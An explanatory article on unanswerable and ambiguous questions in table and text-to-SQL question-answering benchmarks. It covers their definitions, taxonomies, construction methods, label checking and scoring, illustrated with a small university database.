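# Unanswerable questions in table and data question-answering benchmarks: how to write, balance and score them

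## What makes a question about data unanswerable

Table question answering is the task of answering a question in ordinary language from data in rows and columns. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that get one table together with the question and systems that must first search a large collection for the right one. A question may need a single cell or several steps of arithmetic, and an answer may be a number, a name or several sentences of analysis. In text-to-SQL, a closely related task, the system turns the question into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the database runs the query. Text-to-SQL datasets can also be used to test table question answering. A data agent is a language model that itself opens files, runs code or queries, and reports an answer.

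Most table and data question-answering benchmarks contain only questions that the data can answer, but people who do not know what a database holds also ask questions that it cannot answer. A question is unanswerable if no correct computation on the supplied data can answer it. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the data or the question does not settle the answer. Refusing a request on safety grounds is a different behaviour, even if the reply is worded similarly. A benchmark that tests for abstention needs an answerability label on every item, which is the benchmark's classification of the item as answerable or unanswerable. Careful people classify the same question differently, for reasons that the rest of this section explains.

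The idea of including unanswerable questions came to data benchmarks from reading comprehension. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 of them to SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. A strong system that scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one. *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to text-to-SQL with the TriageSQL benchmark, and *Know What I Don't Know* (Bing Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorted ambiguous and unanswerable questions into finer types. *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) put such questions into short conversations where the assistant can ask the user what they meant. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) scored abstention and correct SQL queries together.

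### A small university database

Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, illustrate their benchmark of ambiguous and unanswerable questions with a university database of four tables.

| Table | What each row holds |
|---|---|
| Students | identifier, first and last name, personal email, institutional email, date of birth, date of enrolment, department |
| Teachers | identifier, first and last name, personal email, institutional email, department, date of hire |
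| Courses | identifier, course code, course name, credits, department |
| Enrolments | identifier, student, course, date of enrolment, grade |

A database's schema lists its tables and columns and the links between them. Each row of Enrolments names one student and one course, so a query can find a student's courses and grades. Teachers and courses have no such link, because their tables share only the name of a department.

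### Counting the correct queries

The ABISS definitions start from a question q, a database D and a body of background knowledge K, which might hold a note such as "a passing grade is 18 or more". Let S be the set of all valid queries that someone could write on D. Two queries count as different members of S only if some possible contents of the tables would make them return different results. The queries that matter for q are then

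f(q, D, K) = { s in S : s correctly answers q on D, given K }.

If this set is empty, q is unanswerable. If it has two or more members, q is ambiguous (or underspecified). In the ordinary case, it has exactly one member, as with "How many credits is the Databases course worth?"

No query can correctly answer "List the administrative staff in the engineering department" because the schema has no staff table and no column that marks anyone as administrative. A system can still write a query that lists the engineering teachers, and the database will run it without an error, but the result answers a different question.

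Sullutrone and colleagues give "List recent courses" as their example of ambiguity because "recent" has no threshold. One query could keep the last month and another the last year, and both seem fair. But the Courses table in their schema has no date column, so a query can only apply a threshold by using the enrolment date and treating a course as recent if some student signed up for it lately. A stricter reader could argue that "recent" refers to when the university introduced the course, which the database does not record, and that the set of correct queries is therefore empty. The definitions are exact, but someone still has to judge how loosely a query can interpret a question and still count as one that "correctly answers" it.

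The formal definition also covers all possible contents of the tables, whereas a test usually compares answers on their current contents. In "List the teachers and students in engineering", the condition can apply to the students alone or to both groups. If every teacher at the university works in engineering, both readings return the same rows, and a grader who compares results cannot tell them apart. Sullutrone and colleagues drop such cases from their benchmark. For testing, then, a question is underspecified if it has two or more valid readings that lead to different answers.

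The set S also depends on the available tools. "How many students will enrol next year?" requires a forecast, but standard SQL retrieves and aggregates stored rows. An agent that can fit a trend line in Python can choose from more computations, and it is arguable whether one of them "correctly answers" the question. An answerability label made for text-to-SQL may therefore not hold for a data agent.

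A table can also closely match a question's topic without containing enough information to answer it. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) defines a table's answerability as whether it contains enough information for a valid answer, and separates this from relevance. For each query, the paper builds one table that can answer it and several similar "sibling" tables from the same source that cannot. For a question about this year's enrolments, last year's file would be such a sibling because it has the same columns and students but covers the wrong year.

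Nobody can check every member of S, so in practice "unanswerable" means that people or models looked for a correct query and found none. Sullutrone and colleagues therefore call their questions "operationally unanswerable".

### Kinds of failure

A question can fail for different reasons. ABISS sorts them into eight categories, five of which count as ambiguous and three as unanswerable. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories with nine subcategories. Expression errors cover ambiguity and unclear intent. Premise contradictions occur either within the question or between the question and the schema. A missing premise can be a constraint, a part of the schema, or a mapping from a concept to the columns. The last category, "beyond ability", covers questions that SQL cannot express and questions that need external knowledge. The table below applies both schemes' definitions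 to questions about the university database.

| Kind of failure | Example | ABISS, by Sullutrone and colleagues | PremiseSQL, by Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing column or table | List the administrative staff in the engineering department | Missing schema elements: unanswerable | Question–schema contradiction, or missing schema premise |
| Missing link | Which teacher taught the Databases course? | Missing schema elements: unanswerable | Question–schema contradiction, or missing schema premise |
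| Missing outside knowledge | Show all grades as letters | Missing external knowledge: unanswerable | External knowledge required |
| Missing user information | What are my courses? | Missing user knowledge: ambiguous | No category of its own; nearest is missing constraint |
| Vague term | List recent courses | Lexical vagueness: ambiguous | Ambiguity, or semantic gap |
| Two columns fit | List the students' email addresses | Semantic mapping ambiguity: ambiguous | Ambiguity |
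| Two ways to parse | List the teachers and students in engineering | Structure ambiguity: ambiguous | Ambiguity |
| Contradiction in the question | Which single enrolment dates from both 2019 and 2023? | No category | Internal text contradiction |
| Contradiction in the background notes | Who are the best-performing students? (with two definitions supplied) | Conflicting knowledge: ambiguous | No category |
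| Question beyond SQL | How many students will enrol next year? | No category | Inexpressible in SQL |
| Irrelevant question | What should I cook tonight? | Improper question: unanswerable | No category |

Some of these differences are only gaps in coverage. Lin and colleagues built their flawed questions by altering valid ones or the schema supplied with them, so none of them are small talk. ABISS was designed for systems that receive background notes along with the schema, so it covers conflicting notes.

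Benchmarks classify missing columns differently. ABISS has one category for them. PremiseSQL has two, depending on how the item was made. If the item's author changed the question to ask for something that an intact schema lacks, the item is a question–schema contradiction. If the author left the question alone and withheld part of the schema, it is a missing schema premise. A model cannot distinguish the two from the finished item. TriageSQL labels the same situation "requires external knowledge". Its example is "Which nation is Danilo Di Luca from?", asked of a table from which Zhang and colleagues had deleted the "nation" column. Missing columns are hard to separate from missing outside knowledge in any scheme, since almost any outside fact could have been a column.

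Disagreement over vague terms matters more, because it can change what a system should do. Dong and colleagues offer a usable distinction between ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Their taxonomy has four ambiguous categories (two result columns fit, two filter columns fit, several stored values fit, or the filter term needs a definition) and four unanswerable ones (no such result column, no such filter column, no such value, or no way to join the tables). "Underage patients" is ambiguous because the table has an age column and only the cut-off is undefined. A question about a team from a town "known for its tin mining" is unanswerable because no column relates to mining. By that rule, "recent courses" would probably be unanswerable in the university database, unless the enrolment dates are an acceptable substitute. PremiseSQL puts both kinds of question in one category, "semantic gap",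 which it defines as a concept with no unique mapping to the schema. Its examples include "impactful reviews", where related indicators exist but there is no rule for choosing among them, and "serious allergies", where the table has codes and descriptions but nothing on severity.

The boundary between ambiguous and unanswerable questions is unclear in ABISS. ABISS classes "What are my courses?" as ambiguous on the grounds that the database admits one valid query for each possible user. It classes "Show all grades as letters" as unanswerable because the rule for converting numbers to letters is absent. Yet the first argument could also apply to the second question, with one valid query for each possible conversion rule. The difference seems to be whether the user can supply the missing information. Users know who they are, so a system should ask. The conversion rule is an objective policy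 that belongs in some document, so the system should say that the document is missing. This is a sensible basis for a benchmark, but it depends on what users know rather than on the number of valid queries.

Definitions of unanswerability differ in principle on contradictory questions. Lin and colleagues include a question about a film released both in 1945 and after 2000, and they want the system to abstain. But the question can be translated faithfully into a query with both conditions, which correctly returns nothing. It is hard to see why that query would fall outside the set under the ABISS definition. The argument for abstaining is that someone who asks for an impossible combination has almost certainly made a mistake and would not learn this from an empty table.

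Benchmarks define "unanswerable" differently. TriageSQL has four unanswerable types: ambiguous questions, improper questions, questions that need external knowledge, and questions outside common SQL grammar, such as "Who is the first away team on the chart?", which depends on the position of a row. ABISS and PRACTIQ separate ambiguous from unanswerable questions because the first kind calls for a clarifying question and the second for an explanation of what is missing. PremiseSQL labels both kinds "flawed", and the correct response to either is to abstain. TrustSQL leaves out ambiguous questions because resolving them takes a conversation. It tests five types of "infeasible" question, of which three involve columns that do not exist, one involves tasks beyond SQL, and one requires outside knowledge. Detection rates for "unanswerable questions" therefore cannot be compared across these benchmarks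 without checking which types each rate covers.

### Borderline cases

A correct query can return zero rows, and benchmarks disagree on whether a question that produces such a query is answerable. PremiseSQL includes "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?" among its valid questions. The tables connect games to cities and years, so the query is easy to write, but the rows shown to the models did not include Roma. Lin and colleagues counted a model as right if it wrote the query, and one model did so while noting that the result would be empty. Claude Opus 5.5 declined because Roma did not appear in the city table, and Lin and colleagues scored this as a failure. Dong and colleagues instead label questions about a missing value as unanswerable. Their "nonexistent filter value" category includes, for example, a question about the home ground of the New York Yankees in a table without that team.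 They create these items by deleting the value from the database.

Part of the disagreement comes from the task. A text-to-SQL system delivers a query and may have seen only a few sample rows, so it should not be expected to predict the result. A data agent runs the query and gets the empty result back. What it should then report depends on the question. Suppose someone asks which philosophy students enrolled in 2019 and the query returns no rows. If the Students table lists every student, the answer is "nobody", and abstaining would be an error. But if someone asks when the university hired Professor Okafor and the Teachers table has no Okafor, the question assumes something the data do not support, and the useful reply is that the table has no such teacher. The rows alone cannot show whether a table is complete, so the benchmark designer has to decide this and tell the system.

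Sullutrone and colleagues avoid the issue by removing every answerable or ambiguous question whose reference query returns no rows or only empty values. They explain that a wrong query that also returns nothing would match the reference and be graded as correct. A benchmark built this way never tests whether a system can tell "none" from "not recorded".

A column may also have values missing from only some rows, a case that no category in the ABISS, PremiseSQL or PRACTIQ taxonomies describes. The problem is easy to miss because SQL's averaging function skips empty cells without a warning. Suppose ten students took the Databases course, eight have a grade on record, and those eight average 24 on a scale from 0 to 30. The query returns 24, but the true average of all ten could lie anywhere from 19.2, if both missing grades are 0, to 25.2, if both are 30. "Was the average above 18?" is therefore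 answerable, but "Was the average above 25?" is not. "What was the average?" is answerable for the recorded grades but not for the whole class. Questions about the same column can thus need different labels, and a benchmark author has to work through the arithmetic for each. *Query Carefully* (2025), a study of how to detect unanswerable text-to-SQL questions, reports particular difficulty with missing values and with ambiguous columns and values.

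That example suggests a qualified answer, which gives a result and states what it is based on. "The average is 24 over the eight recorded grades; two are missing" seems better than either a bare 24 or a refusal, but a label with only two values can't represent it. Ambiguous questions raise the same issue. A request for the students' email addresses could mean the personal or the institutional ones, and a system could simply return both columns. Dong and colleagues treat this as good behaviour because it saves the user a turn, and they wrote model responses of this kind for two of their ambiguous categories. The ABISS grading tolerates extra columns, so it would also accept such an answer. PremiseSQL's rules are stricter. Asked for "all the titles" in a database where songs and albums both have titles, Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the ambiguity and then returned both sets together. Lin and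 colleagues gave it credit for noticing the ambiguity but none for the query. That was reasonable here, because the query merged songs and albums into one list without marking which was which, but the objection wouldn't apply to two labelled columns. Returning every interpretation is also impractical for a word like "recent", which has too many possible meanings.

However, adding a qualification does not make an answer to a different question acceptable. When GPT-5.4 was asked the question about serious allergies, it stated that the database had no severity field and then counted all allergies as the closest interpretation. The user learns something from this, but the number is not a count of serious allergies under any reading. Sullutrone and colleagues tell the models that check their unanswerable questions to reject such approximations, including related stored values and assumed thresholds,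 even when the schema allows nothing better. A workable labelling rule might be to accept a restricted answer to the original question ("over the eight recorded grades") but not an answer to a different question.

Finally, a table can contain the information a question needs without having a column for it. The Students table has no age column, but a query can find the youngest student from the dates of birth. PremiseSQL describes a case in which DeepSeek V3.2 wrongly declined to answer "What is the most common first name?" because the table stored full names and had no separate column for first names. A query can split each name at the first space. Before labelling a question unanswerable, an author has to check what a query can derive from the data as well as what the columns are called.

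### The two errors

A system can make two kinds of error about answerability. It can answer an unanswerable question, as when it lists the engineering teachers in reply to a question about administrative staff. It can also abstain on an answerable question, as DeepSeek V3.2 did with the first names, which is called false abstention. Lee and colleagues include both errors among five possible outcomes. On a feasible question, a system can write a correct query, write an incorrect one, or abstain. On an infeasible question, it can abstain, which is correct, or write a query, which is always wrong.

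The two errors do different harm. After a false abstention, the user can see that no answer came and can rephrase the question or ask a colleague. But if the system answers an unanswerable question, the query runs and returns plausible rows that the user has no particular reason to doubt.

Standard text-to-SQL benchmarks cannot detect this second, less visible harm. They score a system by comparing the result of its query with that of a reference query, and an unanswerable question has no reference query. Dong and colleagues give this as one reason earlier datasets often left such questions out, although a large share of real user questions are unanswerable. Suppose two systems each write the correct query for 80% of answerable questions, but one answers every question and the other abstains on all the unanswerable ones and no others. Both score 80% on a benchmark of answerable questions.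 If users then ask each system 100 questions, 25 of them unanswerable, both answer 60 correctly, but the system that never abstains gives 40 wrong answers and the other gives 15.

Omitting unanswerable questions hides the error and also rewards guessing. If every question has an answer, a guess can score but an abstention never does, so a developer who tunes a system to raise its score will train it not to abstain.

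A system that always abstains would get full marks on a set that contains only unanswerable questions. Lin and colleagues therefore keep the valid original of each of their 1,800 flawed questions and test every model on both versions.

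## Writing the unanswerable questions

A language model wrote most of the flawed questions in PremiseSQL by rewriting valid ones. Other benchmark builders have paid people to write unanswerable questions, deleted the data that a question needs, or looked for existing gaps in a dataset. These methods differ in cost, in how closely the questions resemble what users ask, and in how much the builder knows about why each question fails. They also leave different traces, which are features of the finished item, such as an overused phrase or an oddly empty cell, that let a model abstain correctly without working out whether the data can answer the question.

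### People write questions that look answerable

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues gave each crowdworker a whole article and asked for up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph alone could not answer. Each question had to refer to people or things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer, meaning something of the type the question asks for. To encourage imitation, the workers also saw each paragraph's answerable questions from the earlier version of the dataset.

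One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and a careless reader will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act. If the paragraph had named no law, a system could have abstained correctly by noticing that the text contained nothing of the right type. The rule about referring to the paragraph blocks a similar shortcut, abstaining whenever the question and the paragraph share few words. For both people and systems, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer that the worker had supplied.

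The same procedure works on the university database. A worker who sees the Teachers table and the answerable question "When did the university hire Professor Rossi?" might write "When did Professor Rossi retire?" Rossi's row contains a date, but it is the date of hire. "Which building does Professor Rossi teach in?" is also unanswerable, but easier to recognize as such because the database has no data on buildings.

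Some of the methods that SQuAD workers used do not work for tables. In a sample of 100 questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 21 swapped a name, number or date for another, 20 used an antonym and 9 added or removed a negation. A negated question that text cannot answer may be answerable from a table. A sentence about hospital pharmacies that outsource high-risk preparations does not show which functions they have never outsourced, but an ordinary query can answer "Which students have never taken the Databases course?" if the database holds every enrolment. Swapping in a name that the table lacks produces an empty result, which benchmarks label inconsistently. Antonyms such as "retire" for "hire" are safer, as long as no column covers the new word.

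The workers earned $10.50 an hour, and Rajpurkar and colleagues asked them to spend seven minutes on each paragraph. Someone who wrote all five questions therefore earned about 25 cents for each. At that rate, the dataset's 53,775 unanswerable questions would cost about $13,000. Questions about databases would probably cost more, because the writer has to understand a schema and rule out every query that might answer the question.

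In 2018, paying people to write unanswerable questions produced harder ones than automatic methods did. The best system scored 67.6 out of 100, measured by overlap with the correct answer, on a development set with the handwritten questions. It scored 83.0 when the unanswerable items were existing questions moved to a different paragraph of the same article, and 89.6 when a program made them by swapping words. Both automatic methods are much cruder than a current language model, so the comparison doesn't show that people still write harder questions.

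Handwritten questions sound natural, but unlike real users, their writers know that no answer exists. The writers for NewsQA, an earlier set of questions about news articles, were closer to real users in this respect because they saw only a summary of each article. However, Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that only 9.5% of NewsQA's questions were unanswerable. At that rate, getting 1,000 unanswerable questions would mean collecting more than 10,000 in total.

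The builder also has little control over why a handwritten question is unanswerable, because each worker chooses how to make it so. Workers have habits of wording, and if words like "never" appear mostly in the unanswerable questions, a model can learn to abstain when it sees them.

### The builder deletes what the question needs

A builder who already has answerable questions can make them unanswerable by changing the data. In *Know What I don't Know*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) automatically generated ambiguous and unanswerable text-to-SQL items by altering existing ones, and called the results counterfactual examples.

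In Dong and colleagues' procedure, a program reads the reference query for a question and lists the columns the query returns, the columns it filters on and the values it filters for. The builder then deletes one of these from the database. For "How many credits is the Databases course worth?", the query returns the credits column and filters on the course name. Deleting the credits column makes the question unanswerable without changing its wording. The new item and the original form a matched pair, meaning they differ only in what was deleted.

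Deleting a link works in the same way. Without the student column in Enrolments, the university database still lists every student, course and grade, but "Which courses is Anna Bianchi taking?" becomes unanswerable. Dong and colleagues instead have a language model add two tables that connect only to each other, such as a library and its books in a school database. They then use a question that needs a link to the older tables, such as which student borrowed a certain book. For agents, a builder can remove a tool instead of data.

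On a single table, the deletion can be as small as one cell. To test whether systems use the table at all, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024), in *FREB-TQA*, removed the cells that 2,101 questions depended on, and in another version replaced the whole table with a single cell containing "None". A system that still gives the original answer must have memorised it, guessed it or inferred it from something else. Memorisation is possible because the tables came from Wikipedia and financial documents, which a model may have seen in training. Benchmark builders who delete values from public data face the same problem, which they can avoid by using invented data, such as made-up students and grades.

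Deletion requires a reference query for every question, or a record of which cells matter, but it takes little work once those exist. Dong and colleagues got 888 unanswerable questions by deleting columns and values, starting from the 1,034 development questions of Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark. Zhou and colleagues could use annotations that came with the dataset for their financial questions. For the Wikipedia tables, they used a language model to produce the annotations and had to check them.

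The method also gives the builder good control over why a question fails. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023) also changes the schema rather than the question, and cites greater control as the reason. It makes questions ambiguous rather than unanswerable, for example by giving a column two synonyms. This control is incomplete because databases often hold the same fact twice. If the builder deletes the date of enrolment from Students, a system can still estimate when someone joined the university from their first entry in Enrolments.

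Users often do not know what a database contains, and Dong and colleagues defend deletion as realistic on those grounds. But the people who wrote the original questions did know, and they wrote for a database that had the column, so their wording fits the schema more closely than a stranger's would. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* notes that questions in Spider usually repeat column names word for word. After the deletion, the question contains the word "credits" and the schema does not, while in the answerable items nearly every such word has a match. A model could therefore do well by comparing words, without checking whether the data can answer the question.

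Some systems fail to notice even a missing column. Dong and colleagues tested DIN-SQL, a method of prompting a language model to write SQL, on 51 questions whose output column they had deleted. In 23 cases, it wrote a query that used the deleted column.

Emptying a cell leaves a different trace, because a blank in an otherwise full table shows exactly where the builder changed it. If the tables of answerable questions also had blanks, a blank would be a weaker clue.

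### A model adds one flaw to an answerable question

Lin and colleagues mostly left the database alone and changed the question. For each item, they gave GPT-5.1 a schema, an answerable question with its reference query, and the definition of one type of flaw. They told the model to introduce only that flaw, keep the question natural and otherwise unchanged, and give up if no valid change existed. For example, "How many students are there?" has no condition to leave out, so it cannot be turned into a question with a missing constraint. Only items with a missing schema premise keep the original question.

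Suppose the original question is "Which students scored above 27 in the Databases course?" and the flaw is a need for outside knowledge. The model might return "Which students scored above the national average in the Databases course?" The university database has its own students' grades but no national figures, so a system can mistakenly compare each student with the university average instead.

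Limiting each question to one flaw makes the results easier to interpret. If the rewrite had been "Which promising students scored above the national average?", a system might abstain because "promising" is vague, and the benchmark would credit it with noticing that the national average is missing.

A single rewrite takes little effort, but many attempts fail. For the eight types made by rewriting, Lin and colleagues generated 15,192 candidates and used 1,600 after review by a model and then by people. The yield depended heavily on the type. Only 200 of 4,280 candidates for ambiguous questions passed, compared with 457 of 1,108 for questions with internal contradictions. Writing a question that contradicts itself seems much easier than writing one with two equally good readings.

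This method gives the most even balance of question types, with 200 questions for each of nine types. But those proportions come from the taxonomy, and there is no reason to expect real users' questions to match them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the constructed errors may not fully capture the mistakes people make naturally.

A question's wording can also show that it was rewritten. People wrote the original questions, while GPT-5.1 wrote most of the flawed ones, so any pattern in GPT-5.1's writing, such as longer sentences or frequent use of certain verbs, appears only in the flawed questions. Having GPT-5.1 paraphrase the originals would remove much of this difference but make the answerable questions less natural.

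Some questions are recognizably unanswerable from their content alone, even without stylistic cues. A reader doesn't need a database to reject the question about a film released both in 1945 and after 2000. Such questions are useful for testing whether a system checks a question for consistency, but they don't test whether it checks the data. The models that Lin and colleagues tested caught contradictions far more often than ambiguities.

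### Models generate questions by category

Deletion and rewriting both require existing answerable questions, whereas Sullutrone and colleagues start from only a database. They found that asking a model for "an ambiguous question" was not enough, because the result may be difficult but not ambiguous, so each prompt specifies the flaw the question should have.

A model generates the questions in two steps. In the first, it receives a category definition, the schema with some sample rows, a style (formal, colloquial or interrogative) and one of four levels of SQL difficulty. It returns a question, any background notes, and a field called "hidden knowledge". For an unanswerable question, this field explains what is missing. For an ambiguous one, it states the intended reading, and the model produces a separate record for each of two readings. In the second step, the model writes a reference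 query for each answerable or ambiguous record.

For the university database, a benchmark writer might ask a model for a colloquial question that is unanswerable because a relationship is missing. The model could offer "Which engineering prof gives the lowest grades?", with the hidden knowledge that the database does not record who teaches which course. A system could mistakenly join teachers to courses by department, which would give every engineering teacher the same average grade.

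Sullutrone and colleagues generated questions with three large open models from different companies. They requested one question for every combination of model, style, difficulty, database and question type. Two of the 13 question types were answerable. With 11 databases, that makes 5,148 requests for each of their two datasets. Automatic checks then removed almost two thirds of the candidates. The process needs computing time but no annotators, and it can run on a private database that has no existing questions.

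The builder knows the intended reason for failure because the prompt stated it, and a grader can compare this hidden reason with a system's explanation. A builder who deletes a column also knows what is missing, but a handwritten question usually has no such record. The difficulty setting means less for unanswerable questions because it can only describe the query that the question appears to need.

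Two experts reviewed 130 of the finished questions and judged 95% of them realistic. Their review suggests that the questions are plausible, but it doesn't show that users actually ask them. A model given the schema may also write questions about missing data that is easy to think of, such as salaries or telephone numbers, while real users run into less obvious gaps.

Models also wrote the answerable questions, in the same three styles, so the contrast between human and machine prose that affects PremiseSQL doesn't arise. Other patterns can still distinguish the unanswerable questions. Each category has its own prompt, and the model may use a stock phrasing for each. Questions unrelated to the database are recognisable from their topic alone.

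### The builder uses gaps that are already there

Real datasets have unintentional gaps. Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2025), in *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, built questions on the World Bank's country statistics, which cover subjects such as population and school enrolment but lack figures for some countries and years. They wrote 20 question templates with slots for the country, region, indicator and year. A program fills the slots, looks up the figures and computes the answer. The simplest template asks for one indicator in one country in one year. With 248 countries and territories, 94 indicators and 20 years, it allows 466,240 questions.

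The program can also detect which figures are missing, so it can sort the questions as it generates them. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish three cases: full availability, where every relevant value exists; partial availability, as when a question concerns a region and some of its countries have no figure; and missing data, where the answer cannot be computed. They consider questions with partial availability answerable, since the existing values can still be added or averaged, but exclude them from their study. A stricter benchmark builder would label these questions case by case, as with the course average that lacked two grades.

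Suppose the university started entering grades in its database in 2015 and left the older rows blank. The template "What was the average grade in the Databases course in [year]?" then produces an answerable question for 2018 and an unanswerable one for 2013. If a clerk later entered half of the 2013 grades, the 2013 question would move to the partial group.

This is about the easiest way to produce large numbers of items, and the gaps are as realistic as they can be, but the questions are less realistic. Ferguson and colleagues wrote between two and four versions of each template and had GPT-4.1 rephrase the names of the indicators, but the questions still follow fixed templates. The method also produces only questions that are unanswerable because of missing values, so a builder who wants questions with ambiguous terms or missing links has to get them elsewhere.

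Natural gaps also tend to cluster. In the university example, every unanswerable question names a year before 2015, so a model could learn to abstain on early years without checking the table. International statistics probably have similar patterns, with more gaps for small territories and the most recent years. The builder can counter this by choosing answerable questions about the same years and places, if enough exist. The builder also needs to keep a frozen copy of the data, because a later update may fill a gap and make an "unanswerable" label wrong.

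Ferguson and colleagues show how to obtain unanswerable questions from real gaps in the data, but they have not published model results on those questions. They tested models on 400 questions, 20 from each template, all from the answerable part with full data.

### The builder fixes the outcome before the wording

The most controlled procedure is to decide the correct response before writing the question, which reverses the usual order. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used it in *CivicBench* for 400 tasks about four American cities. An agent receives 16 files on one city, including residents' service requests from 2024 and 2025, weather records, district boundaries and population estimates.

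A program first picks a city, a period, a type of service and the kind of claim the task will request. It runs the computation on the files and notes how much of the data the result covers. Then it writes a contract, which specifies the operation, the constraints, the expected answer, the scoring rule and whether the files support the claim. It words the question only after writing the contract, using one of four settings from public administration, such as a planning decision or an oversight review. The agent sees the question and the permitted files but not the contract.

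Each contract specifies one of three outcomes. The table gives the number of CivicBench tasks for each outcome, with an example from the university database.

| Outcome | Tasks | University example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 122 | How many students enrolled in the Databases course in 2023? | The number |
| Qualified answer | 254 | Did grades in engineering courses fall in 2023 because of the new teachers? | The change in grades, with a statement that the data cannot show its cause |
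| Refusal | 24 | At what hour of the day do most students enrol in courses? | A statement that the database stores dates without times, and the number of enrolments per day |

To write the last of these, the builder would start with a contract stating that the time of day is missing and that daily counts are the most detailed figures available. The question might then be "The registry wants extra staff at its busiest hour. Report course enrolments by hour for September 2023."

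Refusals in CivicBench concern either a missing service category or insufficient time detail. A refusal earns credit for respecting the limits of the data only if it identifies a gap that can be verified in the files and returns the most detailed alternative they support. In the university example, neither "This cannot be determined" nor monthly totals would be enough, because the database supports daily totals. This rule separates agents that have examined the data from those that are only cautious, and it makes the response more useful to the person who asked. The daily counts answer a different question, but the agent openly presents them as a substitute.

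The rule also makes it harder for agents to score well on refusal tasks than if they only had to abstain. With an ordinary agent set-up, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.07 out of 1 on the refusal tasks and 0.31 on the direct ones, and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning averaged 0.05 and 0.31. An agent can lose points because it missed the gap or because it found the gap and then computed the wrong alternative, and an average score does not distinguish these two failures. There are only 24 refusal tasks, so a few of them can noticeably change the average.

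Wu and colleagues first had to collect and align more than 2.5 million service requests and write a scoring program for each kind of operation, but adding tasks after that takes little work. The data and their limits are real, but a program phrased the questions, and city officials might ask for other things or ask less precisely.

In return, the builder knows exactly why each task has its outcome. With a handwritten question, someone has to work this out afterwards, and two careful readers may disagree. However, the contract does not prevent the wording from revealing whether a task is answerable. Wu and colleagues tested a predictor that saw only the questions, and it labelled every task's answerability correctly because the program had phrased each kind of outcome so consistently.

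## Checking that the labels are right

A question meant to be unanswerable may still have an answer, even if the benchmark's builder deleted a column or planned the outcome in advance and so knows why it should have none. One correct query is enough to show that a question is answerable, but to show that it is unanswerable, the builder would have to rule out every reasonable reading of it and every way of getting an answer from the data.

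In the university database, "How many credits has Anna Bianchi earned?" is answerable if the background notes say that 18 is a passing grade. A query can find the courses she passed in Enrolments, look up their credits in Courses and add them. The question can still look unanswerable, because no table has a column for credits earned.

### What a wrong label does to the scores

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions labelled unanswerable, but 10 of them can be answered. A perfect model abstains on 90 and answers the other 10 correctly, so it scores 90, while a model that always abstains scores 100.

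Adding 100 correctly labelled answerable questions puts these two models back in the right order, with 95% for the perfect model and 50% for the other. Closer comparisons can still go wrong. Let e be the share of wrong labels in the unanswerable half, a the share of the truly unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and f the share of the mislabelled questions on which it abstains. The model's score on that half is then

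score = (1 − e)a + ef.

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong. A model that gets 95% of the correctly labelled questions right and matches the wrong label on 2% of the others scores 85.7%. A model that gets 90% of the correctly labelled questions right and matches 50% of the wrong labels scores 86.0%, although it is worse on both counts. A high rate of matching wrong labels is quite plausible, because a question that fooled the people who checked the benchmark is probably hard for models too.

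### How many candidates fail review

For PremiseSQL, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro review the 15,192 rewritten questions. The prompt sets the default verdict to "fail" and tells the model to list possible problems, give the strongest reasons for and against the question, and fill in a checklist. The model may pass a question only if every point on the checklist holds and it can refute each objection. Gemini passed 6,408 questions, or 42%. Human reviewers then approved 2,248 of those, or 35%, and the benchmark's 1,600 rewritten questions come from that pool.

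Human reviewers rejected about two thirds of the questions that had passed a model instructed to look for faults. Among questions supposed to need outside knowledge, they approved only 200 of 1,152. These figures may exaggerate how much the reviewers disagreed with the model. Two of the eight types ended with exactly the 200 approvals that the benchmark needed, so the reviewers may have stopped there.

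This filter did not cover the other 200 of the benchmark's 1,800 flawed questions, which had part of the schema withheld. Their labels would be wrong wherever the remaining tables held the same information. Lin and colleagues could not recover the reduced schemas that the models had seen, so they later left these questions out of an analysis of model failures, and nobody can recheck the labels.

### Testing a label by trying to answer the question

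A reviewer who only reads a question and a schema can miss a query that answers the question, even if they would have found it by trying to write one. Sullutrone and colleagues therefore have models attempt the questions. They built two ABISS datasets, one on databases from Spider and one on databases from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark with larger, more realistic databases. Each candidate question goes through up to ten checks, and 37.7% of the Spider candidates and 36.3% of the BIRD candidates pass. The table shows the percentage of questions each check removes, out of those it applies to.

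| Check | What has to hold | Removed, BIRD | Removed, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question is not a duplicate | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 2 | The reference query runs and returns something; two readings give different results | 34.7% | 41.2% |
| 3 | The question fits the definition of its category | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | The reference query answers the question | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 5 | An answerable question with a background note needs that note | 46.0% | 47.9% |
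| 6 | Another model can reach the reference result | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| 7 | No model can answer an "unanswerable" question | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| 8 | The explanation of what is missing is correct and useful | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 9 | No competing category fits better | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 | The question has the requested style | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Three models vote and write queries, but from the third check onwards a model's vote on a question it wrote doesn't count. Sullutrone and colleagues still recorded these votes, and found that models tended to judge their own reference queries more leniently.

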